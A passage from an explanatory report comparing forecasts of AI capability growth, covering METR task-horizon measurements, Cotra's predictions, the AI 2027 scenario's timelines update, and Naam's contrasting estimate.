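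Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. In March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, or a work week, is at the top of the January range but well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks between the forecasts and this measurement. Cotra had also predicted that METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year, and the reliance on estimated human times suggests this was right.

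By November 2026 people were calling the *AI 2027* scenario both too slow and too fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the group that published the scenario, calculated that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. All of the forecasters expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Naam, by contrast, calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times too long for real work at OpenAI and Google.

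Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that is due to AI, while Naam starts from how often agents finish the tasks that employees give them. Both calculations could be right if agents that often fail still save researchers a lot of time. However, the new forecast relies heavily on a single assessment of one company, much of which is redacted.
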